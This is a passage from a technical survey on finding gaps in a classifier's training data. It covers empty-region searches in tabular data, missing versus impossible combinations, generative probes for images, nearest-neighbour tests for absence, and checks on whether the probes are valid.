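Lemley and colleagues used the one-feature-at-a-time strategy in their main demonstration, on 5,522 protein structures with 39 features. All 100 runs found the same largest empty box, with a volume of 0.4375, usually after examining a few thousand boxes at most. The search is therefore repeatable, but a box that fills almost half of a 39-dimensional space can restrict very few features by much. One protein with an extreme value could produce it. For example, if one protein had a count of 16 and the rest had counts from 0 to 9, the gap would be 7/16 of the range, or 0.4375. An auditor looking for missing combinations of values should instead use equal or random growth and check how many features each box restricts.

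### Splitting a table by density

Growing boxes requires each feature's values to have an order, so it doesn't work for categories such as job titles. The tree with synthetic points can handle tables that mix numbers and categories, because a tree can split on either. *Density-based interpretable hypercube region partitioning for mixed numeric and categorical data* (Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues, 2021) also uses a tree for mixed tables, but starts from the real records without adding synthetic points.

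Ackerman and colleagues' method first scores each record by how isolated it is. The score can be the distance to the record's $m$-th nearest neighbour, where the distance between two records is the average of their differences on each feature. For a categorical feature, the difference can be whether the two values match. A regression tree (a decision tree that predicts a number) then predicts this score from the features. Each leaf of the tree is a box in which the records are about equally crowded. After each split, the method cuts away empty space next to the split and along the edges of the new boxes, but only where the empty stretch is longer than a chosen share of the feature's range. Ackerman and colleagues suggest 10%. The user can limit how many features describe a box, for example to three or four.

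The worked example uses a table of 50 wines with two chemical measurements, flavanoids and proline. The tree first splits at a flavanoid level of about 3.3. Proline ranges from 680 to 1,680 across the whole table, but the ten wines above that flavanoid level all have at least 985. The method therefore marks the box with flavanoids above 3.3 and proline below 984.5 as empty. This box covers 11% of the space, and two more boxes bring the empty share to 24%.

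That box could reflect wine chemistry or just chance in a small table. Of the 50 wines, 13 have proline below 984.5. If proline and flavanoids were unrelated, we would expect about 2.6 of the ten high-flavanoid wines to be among those 13, and the chance of none would be about 3%. The chance of finding some gap like this one is higher, because the tree's boundaries were fitted to the same data.

The method also misses some gaps. It doesn't look for empty space inside a box, away from the splits. It takes the range of each feature from the table, so a category that never occurs there can't show up as a gap. Outliers stretch the range. If incomes run up to $200,000, adding a record with $1 million creates an empty region with 80% of the volume. Ackerman and colleagues suggest dropping the most isolated records first, perhaps 1% of them. That makes the boxes more stable but removes the rare cases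 that an audit may be about, so the auditor should keep a list of them.

### Moving points into empty space

Specific inputs to test are sometimes more useful to an auditor than a description of a region. *Into the Void* (Zhang, Estro and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system with four settings, each with 50 levels. In that system, 10,000 known results cover 0.16% of the 6.25 million possible configurations, so a list of the empty ones would include nearly every configuration. The paper's Empty Space Search Algorithm looks for points that are far from the known records but still among them.

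Each search starts with a point at a random position and finds its $k$ nearest records. A record at distance $r$ acts on the point with a force borrowed from the physics of molecules,

$$F(r)=\frac{24\,\varepsilon}{\sigma}\,\bigl(2s^{13}-s^{7}\bigr)\quad\text{with } s=\sigma/r,$$

where $\sigma$ sets the distance scale and $\varepsilon$ the strength. A positive force pushes the point away from the record. The force is zero at about $1.12\,\sigma$, and beyond that distance the record weakly attracts the point. The total force is

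$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} F(r_i)\,u_i,$$

where $u_i$ is the direction from record $i$ to the point. The point then takes a step of fixed length in the direction of the total force. (Anyone programming this from the paper should check the signs, because the printed version would pull the point towards nearby records.)

In an example with one feature, the records are at 0 and 1, the point starts at 0.4, and $\sigma = 0.5$. In units of $24\varepsilon/\sigma$, the record at 0 pushes the point right with a force of 31.6, and the record at 1 pulls it right with a force of 0.09. The point moves right until it reaches the middle, where the two records push it equally hard in opposite directions.

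The search stops when the total force falls below a threshold, when the point breaks a constraint the user has set, or when it runs out of steps. A total force near zero can mean that the point is in the middle of a pocket or that it has moved so far away that no record affects it. The auditor can tell these cases apart by checking whether the nearest records surround the point. In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues used nine neighbours and 400 steps of length 0.001, so a point could travel at most 0.4. The starting positions therefore matter, and Zhang and colleagues concede that random ones are likely to miss important regions.

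For $p$ points, $n$ steps, $d$ features and $N$ records, the method takes on the order of $dknp + np\log N$ operations. With 1,500 points, 20 features, 10,000 records and the settings above, this is roughly 10^8 operations. Delaunay triangulation, an exact geometric method, can need on the order of $N^{d/2}$, which is 10^40. The $\log N$ term assumes fast nearest-neighbour lookup, which usually stops working in high dimensions, but comparing each point with every record would still take only about 10^11 operations.

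The evidence that this algorithm beats random sampling is mixed. Zhang and colleagues tested how well each method found fast and cheap configurations of a storage system, not what share of the gaps it found. Starting from 200 known configurations, the algorithm scored 0.319 and random sampling 0.295, but the difference was not statistically significant. With 1,000 known configurations and a well-trained network to pick the best candidates, the algorithm scored 0.450 and random sampling 0.409, and the difference was significant.

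### Choosing a method

If the features are categories, or can be sorted into a few bands, the auditor should first count the records in each combination of values. The earlier example of ten features with five values each has almost ten million full combinations, but only 1,125 pairs of values and 15,000 triples. If 10,000 records were spread evenly, each pair would have 400 records and each triple 80, so an empty one would stand out. Combinations of five values would average only 3.2 records. About 32,000 of the 787,500 would be empty by chance, so a list of empty ones would be of little use.

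For numeric or mixed features, the tree with synthetic points is a good default because it gives short descriptions and tolerates stray records. The density method is an alternative if the auditor already has a sensible way to measure distance between records. Box growing is useful when a region must be completely empty, for example to check a suspected rule like "no patient under 12 takes this drug". The Empty Space Search Algorithm suits numeric features when the auditor wants probes or when gaps run diagonally, as they do for height and weight, since tall, light people and short, heavy people are rare. Boxes describe the edges of such gaps badly.

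All of these searches favour regions with a large volume, which may have almost no probability, so the auditor should search with one part of the records and count how many of the rest fall in each gap. If none of 5,000 held-out records falls in a gap, the region's probability is below 0.06% with 95% confidence, provided the records are independent and later inputs come from the same source. If ten do, the region was only thinly filled, and about 0.2% of inputs will land there.

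### Impossible and missing combinations

Many empty regions are empty because no real case could fall in them. Researchers who build artificial populations for traffic models have studied this problem because they have to add the people whom a survey missed without inventing impossible ones. *Prediction of rare feature combinations in population synthesis* (2019) uses three sets to distinguish missing combinations from impossible ones. Let $X$ be all combinations of feature values, $X_p$ those that occur in the population and $X_s$ those in the survey. A *sampling zero* is in $X_p$ but not in $X_s$. A *structural zero* is in $X$ but not in $X_p$, and the usual example is a child with a driver's licence.

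Combinations missing from a sample can add up to a large share of the population. Abbasi, Patterson and Farooq (2026), in *Feasible and Novel Synthetic Population Generation with Tabular and Sequential Travel Attributes*, treated a Montreal travel survey of 162,588 people as the whole population and drew a 1% sample from it. The sample contained 14.7% of the combinations, which covered 78.2% of the people, so more than a fifth of the people had a combination that the sample lacked. Tang, Lu and Feng (2025), in *Generating Feasible and Diverse Synthetic Populations Using Diffusion Models*, used 13 features instead of seven and a Korean survey of about 1.07 million people. Even with a 5% sample, the combinations in it covered only 56% of the people.

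The categories in the Korean survey allow about 197 million combinations, of which the full survey contains 264,005, or 0.13%. A single rule, that nobody under 15 has a driver's licence, eliminates almost 12 million combinations. An auditor can delete every synthetic point that breaks such a rule before searching, so that the tree doesn't report combinations known to be impossible as gaps.

For the combinations that remain, it helps to calculate how many records there would be if the features were unrelated. In the Korean survey, 4.96% of people are aged five to nine and 60.13% of all people have a licence. A sample of 53,506 people would then include about 1,600 children of that age with licences, so finding none can't be chance. Only 0.42% of people are aged 85 to 90 and 0.31% commute by taxi, so the expected number with both is 0.7. Even if the two features were unrelated, a sample of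 this size would include no such people about half the time. When the expected number is large and there are no records, something is keeping the combination out, but it could be the way the team collected the data. For example, photographs of waterbirds on land may be missing only because the photographer stayed at the lake.

Generative models don't solve this problem either. *A Large Language Model for Feasible and Diverse Population Synthesis* (2025) notes that most of them have no explicit way to tell whether an empty combination is possible, and in practice models that produce more of the possible ones also tend to produce more of the impossible ones. In *A Deep Generative Model for Feasible and Diverse Population Synthesis* (2022), a VAE produced missing combinations that covered a further 23.5% of the population, but 20.8% of its artificial people had combinations that counted as impossible.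 A GAN covered a further 18.3%, with 11% impossible. The diffusion model that Tang, Lu and Feng trained on the 5% sample did better on coverage, adding at least 27 percentage points, with 19% impossible.

These figures probably overstate the number of impossible people, because "impossible" here means only that the combination is absent from the full survey. The Korean survey covers about 2% of the country. A 5% sample of it missed 88% of its combinations, so the survey itself must miss many combinations that exist in the country.

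One verified record from any source, such as a census or another hospital, proves that a combination is possible, but no number of records without it can prove it impossible. An auditor therefore needs a reason to call a combination impossible, such as a definition, a law or a physical limit, and should have someone who knows the field check that reason. For example, Ackerman and colleagues cite a lawyer without a law degree as an impossible combination, but California and a few other US states let people qualify through supervised study in a law office. A rule that removed this combination would hide a real gap.

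## Generating probes for images and other complex inputs

The searches in the previous section need columns that are each meaningful on their own. Photographs have no such columns, because the brightness of one pixel reveals almost nothing about what the picture shows. A decision tree that used each pixel as a feature might find that no training image has pixel 300 above 0.9 and pixel 412 below 0.1, but nobody could use that description to take the missing photographs.

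An auditor can instead generate realistic images first and then check which of them have no similar training example. But the generator also learned from data, possibly the same data, so it may be unable to produce images from regions that the training data miss.

### Samples from between the clusters

Diffusion models do produce such inputs by accident. Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, showed this first with single numbers instead of images. They trained a diffusion model on 50,000 points drawn from three equally likely bell curves, centred at 1, 2 and 3 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and then generated 100 million samples. A point halfway between two neighbouring centres is ten standard deviations from both. Even 100 million draws from the true distribution would probably include no point more than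 six standard deviations from its own centre, but the model generated points throughout the gaps between neighbouring centres. They call this *mode interpolation*, where a mode is a cluster in which the data concentrate.

The model generated fewer samples between clusters when it was trained on more points or took more steps to remove the noise. It also generated fewer between clusters that were farther apart. When the third cluster was at 4 instead of 3, far fewer samples fell between 2 and 4 than between 1 and 2. In two dimensions, with 25 clusters in a square grid, samples appeared between side-by-side clusters but not between diagonal neighbours.

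The cause lies in the function that the network has to learn. At each step, a diffusion model moves a noisy point in the direction in which the density rises, using an estimate of the *score*,

$$s(x)=\frac{d}{dx}\log p(x).$$

Near a single bell curve with centre $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the score is $(\mu-x)/\sigma^2$. Between the clusters at 1 and 2, it therefore switches from pointing at 1 to pointing at 2, and with $\sigma=0.05$ it jumps from about −189 at $x=1.49$ to +189 at $x=1.51$. A neural network approximates this jump with a smoother curve. If that curve rose in a straight line from −160 at 1.4 to +160 at 1.6, the push towards 1 at $x=1.45$ would be 80 instead of 180, and some points would run out of sampling steps before they reached a cluster. When Aithal and colleagues replaced the network's estimate with the exact score, no samples fell between the clusters, which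 is strong evidence for this explanation.

The second experiment used images of 64 by 64 pixels, divided into three columns. A triangle could appear in the first column, a square in the second and a pentagon in the third, each with probability one half, so no training image contained the same shape twice. A diffusion model trained on 5,000 of these images repeated a shape in about 5% of its output. The interpolation can't have taken place in the pixels, because averaging two training images would give two faint squares rather than two solid ones. In a t-SNE plot of the network's internal representations, the images with two squares lay between those with one square near the top and those with one near the bottom. This evidence is weaker than the test with the exact score, because t-SNE can distort distances between clusters.

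They also trained a model on 5,000 photographs of hands against a white background. Of 130 generated images that they labelled manually, 88 showed five fingers and 40 showed too many or too few. The sample is too small and informal to give a reliable rate, and the decisive test can't be repeated here because nobody can compute the exact score for photographs of hands. But the result shows that a generator can produce sharp, detailed images that fall outside its training data.

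These are useful probes for an audit. An image with two squares lies outside the support of the training distribution, but it is a valid input for a classifier that detects squares. An image of a hand with six fingers is also valid, since some people have six fingers, but an image of a hand with eight may not be.

An auditor can look for such samples by reversing a filter that Aithal and colleagues designed to remove them. At each denoising step, the model estimates the finished image. This estimate settles for ordinary samples but keeps changing until late in the process for interpolated ones. The filter measures the variance of the estimate over a chosen range of steps. On the shapes, it caught 95% of the images with repeated shapes and wrongly flagged 5% of the others. Because only 5% of the images had repeated shapes, about half of those flagged would be ordinary. On the hands, it caught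 80% of the malformed ones and wrongly flagged 19% of the rest, so about 65% of the flagged images in the labelled sample would be malformed. That is accurate enough for a shortlist, but the right range of steps differed between data sets, and an auditor would have to find it by looking at examples.

### Counting combinations of latent features

With mode interpolation, the auditor can't control which gaps the probes come from. A more systematic approach is to treat the latent dimensions of a generative model like the columns of a table.

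Byun and Rayadurgam (2020), in *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance*, trained a VAE with eight latent dimensions on MNIST digits. They cut each dimension at about −0.43 and 0.43, which gives three sections of equal probability under a standard normal distribution. The encoder gives each image a code that falls into one section per dimension, so each image belongs to one of $3^8 = 6{,}561$ combinations of sections. *Latent combination coverage* is the share of these combinations that contain at least one image.

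The MNIST training set covered 88.8% of the combinations, leaving about 735 empty. A much larger collection of handwritten digits, with 28,000 images of each digit, covered 83.6%. Images of a single digit covered 14% to 30%, so the measure responds to variety. *Neuron coverage*, an older measure of the share of a classifier's units that a set of inputs activates, was about 73% for every digit alone and for all ten together.

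If the 60,000 training images were spread evenly over the 6,561 combinations, each would hold about nine, and we would expect fewer than one to be empty by chance. But not all of the 735 empty combinations represent kinds of digit that the training data miss. The encoder gives each image a small distribution of codes, and Byun and Rayadurgam used only its mean. VAE training pushes the distributions as a whole towards the standard normal, so their means tend to bunch closer to zero and leave few images in the outer sections. An auditor can partly correct this by placing the cuts so that a third of the training codes fall into each section. The latent dimensions may also be correlated, in which case some combinations would stay empty even with unlimited data.

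As with tables, more dimensions soon give too many full combinations to check, so the auditor has to count pairs or triples instead. Software testers do the same for programs with many settings. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) applies this idea to machine learning. As that paper defines it, *t-way coverage* is the share of valid combinations of $t$ values that appear in a data set. For $t=2$ and the eight dimensions above, there are 28 pairs of dimensions with nine combinations of sections each:

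$$\binom{8}{2}\times 3^2 = 28\times 9 = 252.$$

For triples, the count is $56\times 27 = 1{,}512$. The 60,000 images average 6,667 per pairwise combination and 2,222 per triple, so an empty combination is very unlikely to be due to chance. But pairwise counts can miss a gap that involves three dimensions, because each of its pairs may occur elsewhere in the data.

In *Input Distribution Coverage*, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2023) developed this into a measure for test sets. Before counting, their method drops latent dimensions that encode nothing. In their example, a VAE with six latent dimensions was trained on pictures of simple figures. Five dimensions controlled horizontal position, vertical position, size, rotation and shape, and the sixth had no visible effect. The method also leaves out combinations too far from typical codes. In an eight-dimensional standard normal distribution, for example,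 99% of codes lie at a distance of about 1.2 to 4.7 from the origin.

It also uses an OOD detector to discard unfamiliar test inputs, because invalid inputs can raise coverage scores without improving the test set (*Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, 2021). This filter makes sense for grading a test set, but in an audit it could hide a gap by discarding valid inputs, such as drawings of dogs when the training data contain only photographs.

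Latent coverage is somewhat related to finding errors. Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues (2023), in *TEASMA*, examined seven image classifiers and grouped each one's errors into clusters with a likely common cause. They then used the latent coverage of a set of images to predict what share of these clusters the set would reveal. Predicted and actual shares were closely correlated, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.90, but the predictions were typically off by 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. The relationship also had a different shape for each classifier, so the same coverage figure can't serve as a pass mark for all of them. Part of the correlation may come from size alone, because the method fits its predictions to image sets of varying sizes, and larger sets usually cover more combinations and reveal more errors.

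An auditor can turn the counts into probes by encoding the training set, listing the empty combinations, drawing a few codes from each and decoding them into images. *CIT4DNN* (Dola, McDaniel and colleagues, 2024) automates a version of this that covers every combination, whether or not the training data fill it. The program builds a list of rows, each naming one section for every latent dimension, so that every combination of $t$ sections appears in at least one row. It then draws a code for each row. With two dimensions of ten sections each, it takes ten rows to include every section and 100 to include every pair.

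The program can also restrict the codes to a thin shell far from the origin, where the VAE's assumed distribution puts little probability. One example used nine dimensions with 20 sections each and a shell that random sampling would hit about once in 10,000 attempts. For such rare inputs, *CIT4DNN* reports higher coverage than random sampling with about a millionth as many images. The program was built to maximise this kind of coverage, so the comparison favours it. A code far from the origin is improbable under the VAE's assumed distribution, but the training data may still contain similar images.

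Latent dimensions also have no names. In the example with simple figures, they matched features that people recognise, but the data set's designers had deliberately varied five independent features. In most data, someone has to look at the decoded images to learn what "dimension 3 low and dimension 7 high" means. Decoding can also go wrong, because a decoder that wasn't trained on codes from an empty section may turn them into ordinary inputs. The auditor should therefore run each probe back through the encoder and check that it returns to the section it came from.

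### Searching for a chosen confidence

An auditor may be less interested in empty regions in general than in those where the classifier's confidence is high. *Bayes-TrEx* (Booth, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) can search for these directly by looking for images that are likely under a generator and that also produce a chosen confidence.

Let $g$ be the generator, $z$ a latent code with density $p(z)$, and $f_i$ the probability that the classifier assigns to class $i$. To find images with a confidence near 1 in that class, the method draws codes with a probability proportional to

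$$p(z)\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\bigl(f_i(g(z))-1\bigr)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The first factor favours typical images and the second favours the chosen confidence. With $\sigma=0.05$, the paper's value, a code whose image gets a confidence of 0.95 keeps 61% of its weight, and one at 0.80 keeps 0.03%. Some tolerance is needed because the codes that give exactly the target value can form a set with no volume, which a random search would never hit. The method explores the distribution with *Markov chain Monte Carlo*, a random walk that spends more time where the weight is higher. For MNIST, 2,000 steps at about 1.2 seconds each took roughly 40 minutes on one graphics card.

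The most relevant experiment gave the classifier and the generator different data. A digit classifier was trained only on 0, 1, 3, 6 and 9, and a GAN only on 2, 4, 5, 7 and 8. Every image from the GAN therefore came from a known gap in the classifier's data, and none of the classifier's five answers could be right. The search still found images that the classifier assigned to 0, 1 or 9 with around 99% confidence. A clothing classifier trained without bags confidently labelled various bags as sandals, shirts and ankle boots.

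For scenes of simple solid objects, Booth and colleagues used a rendering program instead of a learned generator. They added cones, a shape absent from the classifier's training data, and removed all cubes. The classifier was 98.5% confident that one of these scenes contained a cube. When a renderer is available, an auditor can again work with named features, and so can use the methods for tables.

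Targeted search also finds cases that a test set barely contains. For 84 of 10,000 MNIST test images, the classifier confidently predicted a digit other than the label, but 60 of those images were mislabeled. Only 12 test images were ambiguous, with the classifier giving each of two digits a probability of 40% to 60%. Those images covered ten of the 45 possible pairs of digits, while the search found ambiguous images for 38 pairs.

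A failed search is harder to interpret because the search may have been poor or there may have been little to find. With sharp images from a GAN, the method rarely found ambiguous digits. To find out why, Booth and colleagues trained a second classifier to be unsure about every digit. The same search succeeded for all ten pairs they tried, so the original classifier was rarely unsure about sharp images. An auditor who finds no confident probes in a region should run a similar control before drawing any conclusion.

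SINVAD, described by Kang, Feldt and Yoo in *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike*, searches for the boundary between classes. It starts from the latent code of a real image and changes it at random. Among the changed codes whose images get a different class, it favours those closest to the original code, so the search ends just across the boundary. On MNIST, the gap between the two highest class probabilities averaged 0.06 for the images it found and almost 1 for ordinary test images.

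Searching latent codes instead of pixels should keep the images realistic. Kang, Feldt and Yoo tested this by asking about 300 people for each of two data sets to rate how much an image resembled each of two classes. People found SINVAD's images more ambiguous than images altered pixel by pixel, although the effect was small to medium. Pixel changes often moved an image across the classifier's boundary without making it look like a different class.

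Neither method checks whether the training data lack similar images. When the classifier and generator are trained on the same data, a search for high confidence will mostly return typical training-like images, because the factor $p(z)$ gives them more weight. An auditor can avoid this by restricting the search to codes from empty combinations. Like the fooling images in the second section, the resulting probes can't show how common confident answers are, so the auditor also needs a separate set of probes drawn without regard to the classifier.

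### Testing whether training data are absent

A probe counts as evidence of a gap only if the training set has nothing like it. Pixel-by-pixel distance is a bad measure of likeness, since moving an object slightly to one side changes thousands of pixels. The usual solution is to compare images in the feature space of a separate network. Several recent studies use DINOv2, a general-purpose image network trained without labels. The classifier under audit is a poor choice because it may have learned to ignore the difference that matters. For example, a classifier of bird species might give a gull almost the same features on water and on land.

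The test runs as follows:

1. Set aside real inputs from the same source as the training data, which neither the classifier nor the generator has used. Keep related records together, so that frames of one video don't end up on both sides.
2. Compute features for the training examples, the held-out inputs and the probes with the same network.
3. For each held-out input, measure the distance to its nearest training examples, for instance to the fifth nearest. A single nearest neighbour could be a stray or mislabelled example.
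4. Do the same for each probe.
5. Choose a threshold that only a small share of held-out inputs exceed, such as 1%, and keep the probes that lie beyond it.
6. Group these probes by similarity, and look at each group next to its nearest training examples.

The auditor needs the held-out inputs to interpret a probe's distance from the training data. The results on convex hulls in the first section suggest that in high dimensions every new input is some way from its neighbours, so a distance of 14 in feature space indicates a gap only if it is unusually large compared with the distances of real inputs. Suppose the auditor has 2,000 held-out images and sets the threshold so that 20 of them exceed it. If the probes were distributed like real data, about 100 of 10,000 would exceed it. If 600 do, ordinary variation among real inputs would explain only about 100 of them.

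Generated images can differ from photographs in sharpness or texture, which may place them far from the training data even when their subject is ordinary. Kang, Feldt and Yoo found that their ten-class classifier correctly labelled 67.4% of small ImageNet test images, but only 59.5% after the images had passed through a large VAE and 32.6% after a simple one. An auditor who uses a VAE should therefore also encode and decode the held-out images and measure the distances of the reconstructions. If 10% of the reconstructions lie beyond the threshold, then finding 600 of 10,000 probes beyond it is not evidence of a gap in the training data.

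A single threshold also ignores that some regions are more crowded than others. Between two dense clusters, a probe can be in an empty spot and still be closer to its neighbours than a typical image in a sparse region. A local version of the test draws a ball around each training example $x_i$ whose radius $\rho_i$ is the distance to its own $k$-th nearest training neighbour. A probe $y$ counts as absent from the data if it lies outside every ball:

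$$\lVert y-x_i\rVert>\rho_i\quad\text{for all } i.$$

Outliers can make this version count empty regions as covered. Take eleven training points at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, plus one at 5, with $k=1$. The radius is 0.1 for the first eleven and 4 for the outlier, whose ball stretches from 1 to 9. A probe at 3 would then count as covered, though the nearest training point is two units away. Limiting every radius to the median, here 0.1, prevents this. Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2025) use this limit in *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* when they measure how realistic generated images are. Held-out inputs are still necessary, because some real inputs will also fall outside every ball.

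Grouping the probes in the last step gives a data team something to act on. One odd image could be an accident, but 80 probes that all show waterbirds on grass, with only waterbirds on lakes among their nearest training examples, show a gap in the training data. Some groups will consist of invalid images, which the auditor has to remove before testing the classifier. The size of a group doesn't indicate how often such inputs occur in practice, since it depends on how the auditor chose the codes. And if the feature network misses a difference, such as a faint mark on an X-ray, the test will miss it too. The auditor can check the test by removing one known kind of image from the training examples and seeing whether the test flags it. The same nearest-neighbour distance can also serve as a warning signal once a classifier is in use.

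### What the generator cannot reach

A generator trained on the classifier's own data can recombine what the data contain. It can add a second square to a picture or place a familiar bird on an unfamiliar background, if it has learned to represent the parts separately. But we shouldn't expect it to generate a rooster if no training image shows one. It is also poor at generating things that are rare in the data. Kang, Feldt and Yoo give the example of a set of faces with few people from one ethnic group. A VAE trained on this set will seldom generate faces from that group, so it will produce few probes for the group the auditor most needs to test.

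A generator pretrained on a much broader collection of images doesn't share the gaps of the classifier's data. With a text-to-image model, an auditor can request an image of a duck in a forest. This works well, but only for gaps that someone has thought to describe. Broad generators also have gaps. Aithal and colleagues cite work in which diffusion models failed to learn concepts with fewer than 10,000 training examples. For specialised inputs, such as readings from one factory's sensors, there may be no broad generator. Where one exists, its images may still differ in style from the classifier's data, so the test for absence could flag all of them for style alone.

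A generator trained on the same data is therefore better for finding unexpected combinations of familiar features, because its images match the data in style and the auditor can search its latent space without specifying in advance what to look for. A generator trained on broader data is better for finding features that the original data lack entirely.

Both can also fail to produce things that are in their training data, and an auditor can measure this by reversing the nearest-neighbour test. The auditor draws a ball around each real image, as before, and calculates the share of balls that contain at least one generated image. This standard measure, called Coverage, is often too high because one generated image can fall into many balls. If ten real photographs of ostriches lie close together and the generator produces one ostrich in the middle of them, that image falls into all ten balls,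 so all ten photographs count as covered.

*CADMA* (2026) corrects this by pairing each real image with at most one generated image, and each generated image with at most one real one. If $N$ is the number of real images and $N^{\text{mat}}$ the largest possible number of pairs, then

$$\text{matched coverage}=\frac{N^{\text{mat}}}{N}.$$

For the ten ostriches, matched coverage is 10% and ordinary coverage is 100%. The 90-percentage-point difference is the share of real images in regions that the generator reaches too rarely. If a real image's ball contains no generated images, the generator doesn't reach that region at all.

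*CADMA* applied this to 25,000 images from StyleGAN-XL, a GAN trained on CIFAR-10. The generator produced no old-fashioned aircraft or roosters, too few ostrich-like birds, and too many red cars. An auditor who relied on this generator would get no probes of roosters in unusual settings, and might conclude from their absence that the classifier's data have no gaps there.

Salvy and colleagues give a sense of how common such shortfalls are. Their measure counts the generated images in each ball, gives full credit once there are $k$ of them, and rescales the result so that a score of 0.4 means the generated set covers the data as well as a set in which 40% of the images are real and the rest are useless. The best scores were about 0.4 on CIFAR-10 and on a collection of faces, 0.7 on bedrooms and 1.0 on ImageNet, and they rose with the size of the training set. In a set that is 40% real, a ball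 that should hold five images would hold two on average, so a score of 0.4 could reflect thin coverage nearly everywhere rather than a failure to reach most of the data. The images came from generators available in 2023, and newer ones may do better.

These measures can reveal that a generator fails to produce something only if that thing appears in the real images used for comparison. If the auditor compares a generator with its own training data, and that data has no roosters, the generator can score perfectly without producing one. The best check is a comparison with real images from another source, such as a second hospital or a public collection. Any valid image from that source that lies far from both the training data and the probes shows a gap that the generator has missed.

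## Checking the probes and reading the classifier's answers

A probe that lies far from every training example may show a real gap or may be nonsense, and distance alone can't distinguish the two. For example, a waterbird standing on grass and a smear of feathers with two beaks could be equally far from the photographs in a bird data set. The classifier can be right or wrong about the waterbird's species, but the smear has no correct answer, so the classifier's response to it reveals little about the training data.

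In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) call an input valid if a person who knows the field can confidently give it one of the task's labels. By this definition, a valid input need not look realistic. For example, a heavily edited photograph may still plainly show a dog.

### Invalid tests and inflated coverage

*Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* measured how many invalid images three automatic test generators produce when applied to eight classifiers of handwritten digits and house numbers. The generators search for inputs that make a classifier fail while activating as many of its units as possible. DeepXplore changes the lighting or covers parts of an image, DLFuzz adds faint noise, and DeepConcolic computes inputs that activate particular units.

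The paper judged validity with a VAE trained on the same data as the classifier. The VAE reconstructs each image and estimates the image's probability given that reconstruction, which tends to be high for images similar to the training data. Images below a cut-off counted as invalid. For the digit classifiers, the cut-off was set to best separate real digits from pictures of clothing. On average, 42% of the generated tests were invalid by this standard, including every test from DeepConcolic.

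Invalid tests can also raise neuron coverage. In one example, 100 valid tests from DeepXplore activated 36 of the 52 units in a small digit classifier, a coverage of 0.692. Adding 100 invalid tests raised this to 42 units, or 0.808.

*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 89 papers on testing methods that aim for high coverage. These methods assume that wider coverage makes tests more likely to reveal errors. Guo and colleagues list the relation between coverage of a network's internals and the goals of testing as an open problem, and Riccio and Tonella cite experiments in which higher neuron coverage did not reliably expose more failures. An auditor therefore shouldn't treat rising neuron coverage as a sign that the probes are filling a gap.

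### The circularity of density filters

The 42% figure counts tests that the VAE scored as unlike the training data, and some of those may have had a correct answer. Valid inputs from a gap are also unlike the training data, so a density filter used in an audit removes the probes that the search was meant to find, along with the nonsense inputs. A looser cut-off keeps more of both.

Riccio and Tonella tested how much this matters by comparing filters' judgments with people's. They took images from five test generators and asked 220 people to label them or mark them as invalid, with two people assessing each image. They then ran the images through the VAE filter described above and through SelfOracle, a similar filter that sets its cut-off from the training data alone.

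The first filter rejected 65 of the 75 digits altered by DeepXplore that people judged valid, and accepted all 18 that people judged invalid. MNIST digits have a plain black background, so a little grey there makes an image unlike the VAE's training images without making it harder for a person to read. The filter also rejected all 76 images of house numbers that another generator, DeepJanus, had redrawn in black and white, although people judged 46 of them valid.

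The filters failed in the opposite way on ImageNet photographs. Both accepted all 80 generated images, including six that people judged invalid. ImageNet contains so many textures and edges that a VAE trained on it can reconstruct even an incoherent patchwork of them.

On average across generators and data sets, the filters' decisions matched human judgments 78% of the time, which Riccio and Tonella consider good agreement. But people judged most of the images valid, so a rule that accepted every image would have matched their judgments about 88% of the time, averaged the same way.

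Which probes get rejected also depends on the density model. The VAE in *Distribution-Aware Testing* rejected fewer than half of DLFuzz's digits for each classifier, but PixelCNN++, another density model, rejected all of them. An auditor can still use density scores to decide which probes people should look at first, as long as the auditor doesn't discard any probe for a low score alone.

### Other ways to check validity

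People provide the most direct check, but they are slow and sometimes disagree. In Riccio and Tonella's study, the two assessors agreed on the validity of at least 93% of the digits from each generator, but only 68% to 76% of the house numbers. Riccio and Tonella discarded the images on which the assessors disagreed. An auditor should keep such images in a separate group, because real inputs can be ambiguous too.

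Software can reduce the human work. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (Ghobari, Amini and colleagues, 2025) describes a small classifier trained to judge altered photographs using 13 measures of how each differs from its original. If the classifier's confidence is too low, a person judges the image, and the classifier retrains on the answer. The average accuracy was 97% on a public data set and pictures of power-grid equipment with added snow, rain or fog. The method needs an original for comparison, so it doesn't suit probes generated from scratch.

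Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2026), in *DeepNaqqal*, instead trained a network on people's judgments of generated images. Its accuracy was up to 14% higher than the best existing validator's, and it worked on images from generators not used in its training. But the training data for such a network also have gaps, and an unusual valid probe may fall in one of them.

Another option is to restrict the generator so that it is unlikely to produce invalid images. DeepJanus represents a digit as a curve with control points and moves those points, so the result is always a set of strokes on a plain background. On MNIST, excluding images on which people disagreed, they judged all of its images valid, and 93% still showed the original digit. On house numbers, which the same representation fits badly, 61% were valid, and only 9% of those still showed the original digit. Riccio and Tonella found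 no suitable representation for ImageNet photographs.

Simulators extend this approach to whole scenes. A rendering program builds a scene from named objects, so the scene description also supplies the label. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026) point out in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* that methods based on an explicit model of the domain depend on how faithful the model is. For example, if a driving simulator has no wet roads, it can't show how a classifier handles reflections on them.

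An auditor can also use a generator trained on broader data. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) compared VAEs and GANs trained only on the classifier's data with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model pretrained on a broad collection of images and then fine-tuned on each classifier's data. A search then altered latent codes until the classifier's answer changed, and people checked the resulting images. The table gives the counts for the larger of two step sizes.

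| Data set | Generator | Images that changed the answer | Valid | Valid and still showing the original class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | VAE | 99 | 73 | 36 |
| | GAN | 96 | 67 | 42 |
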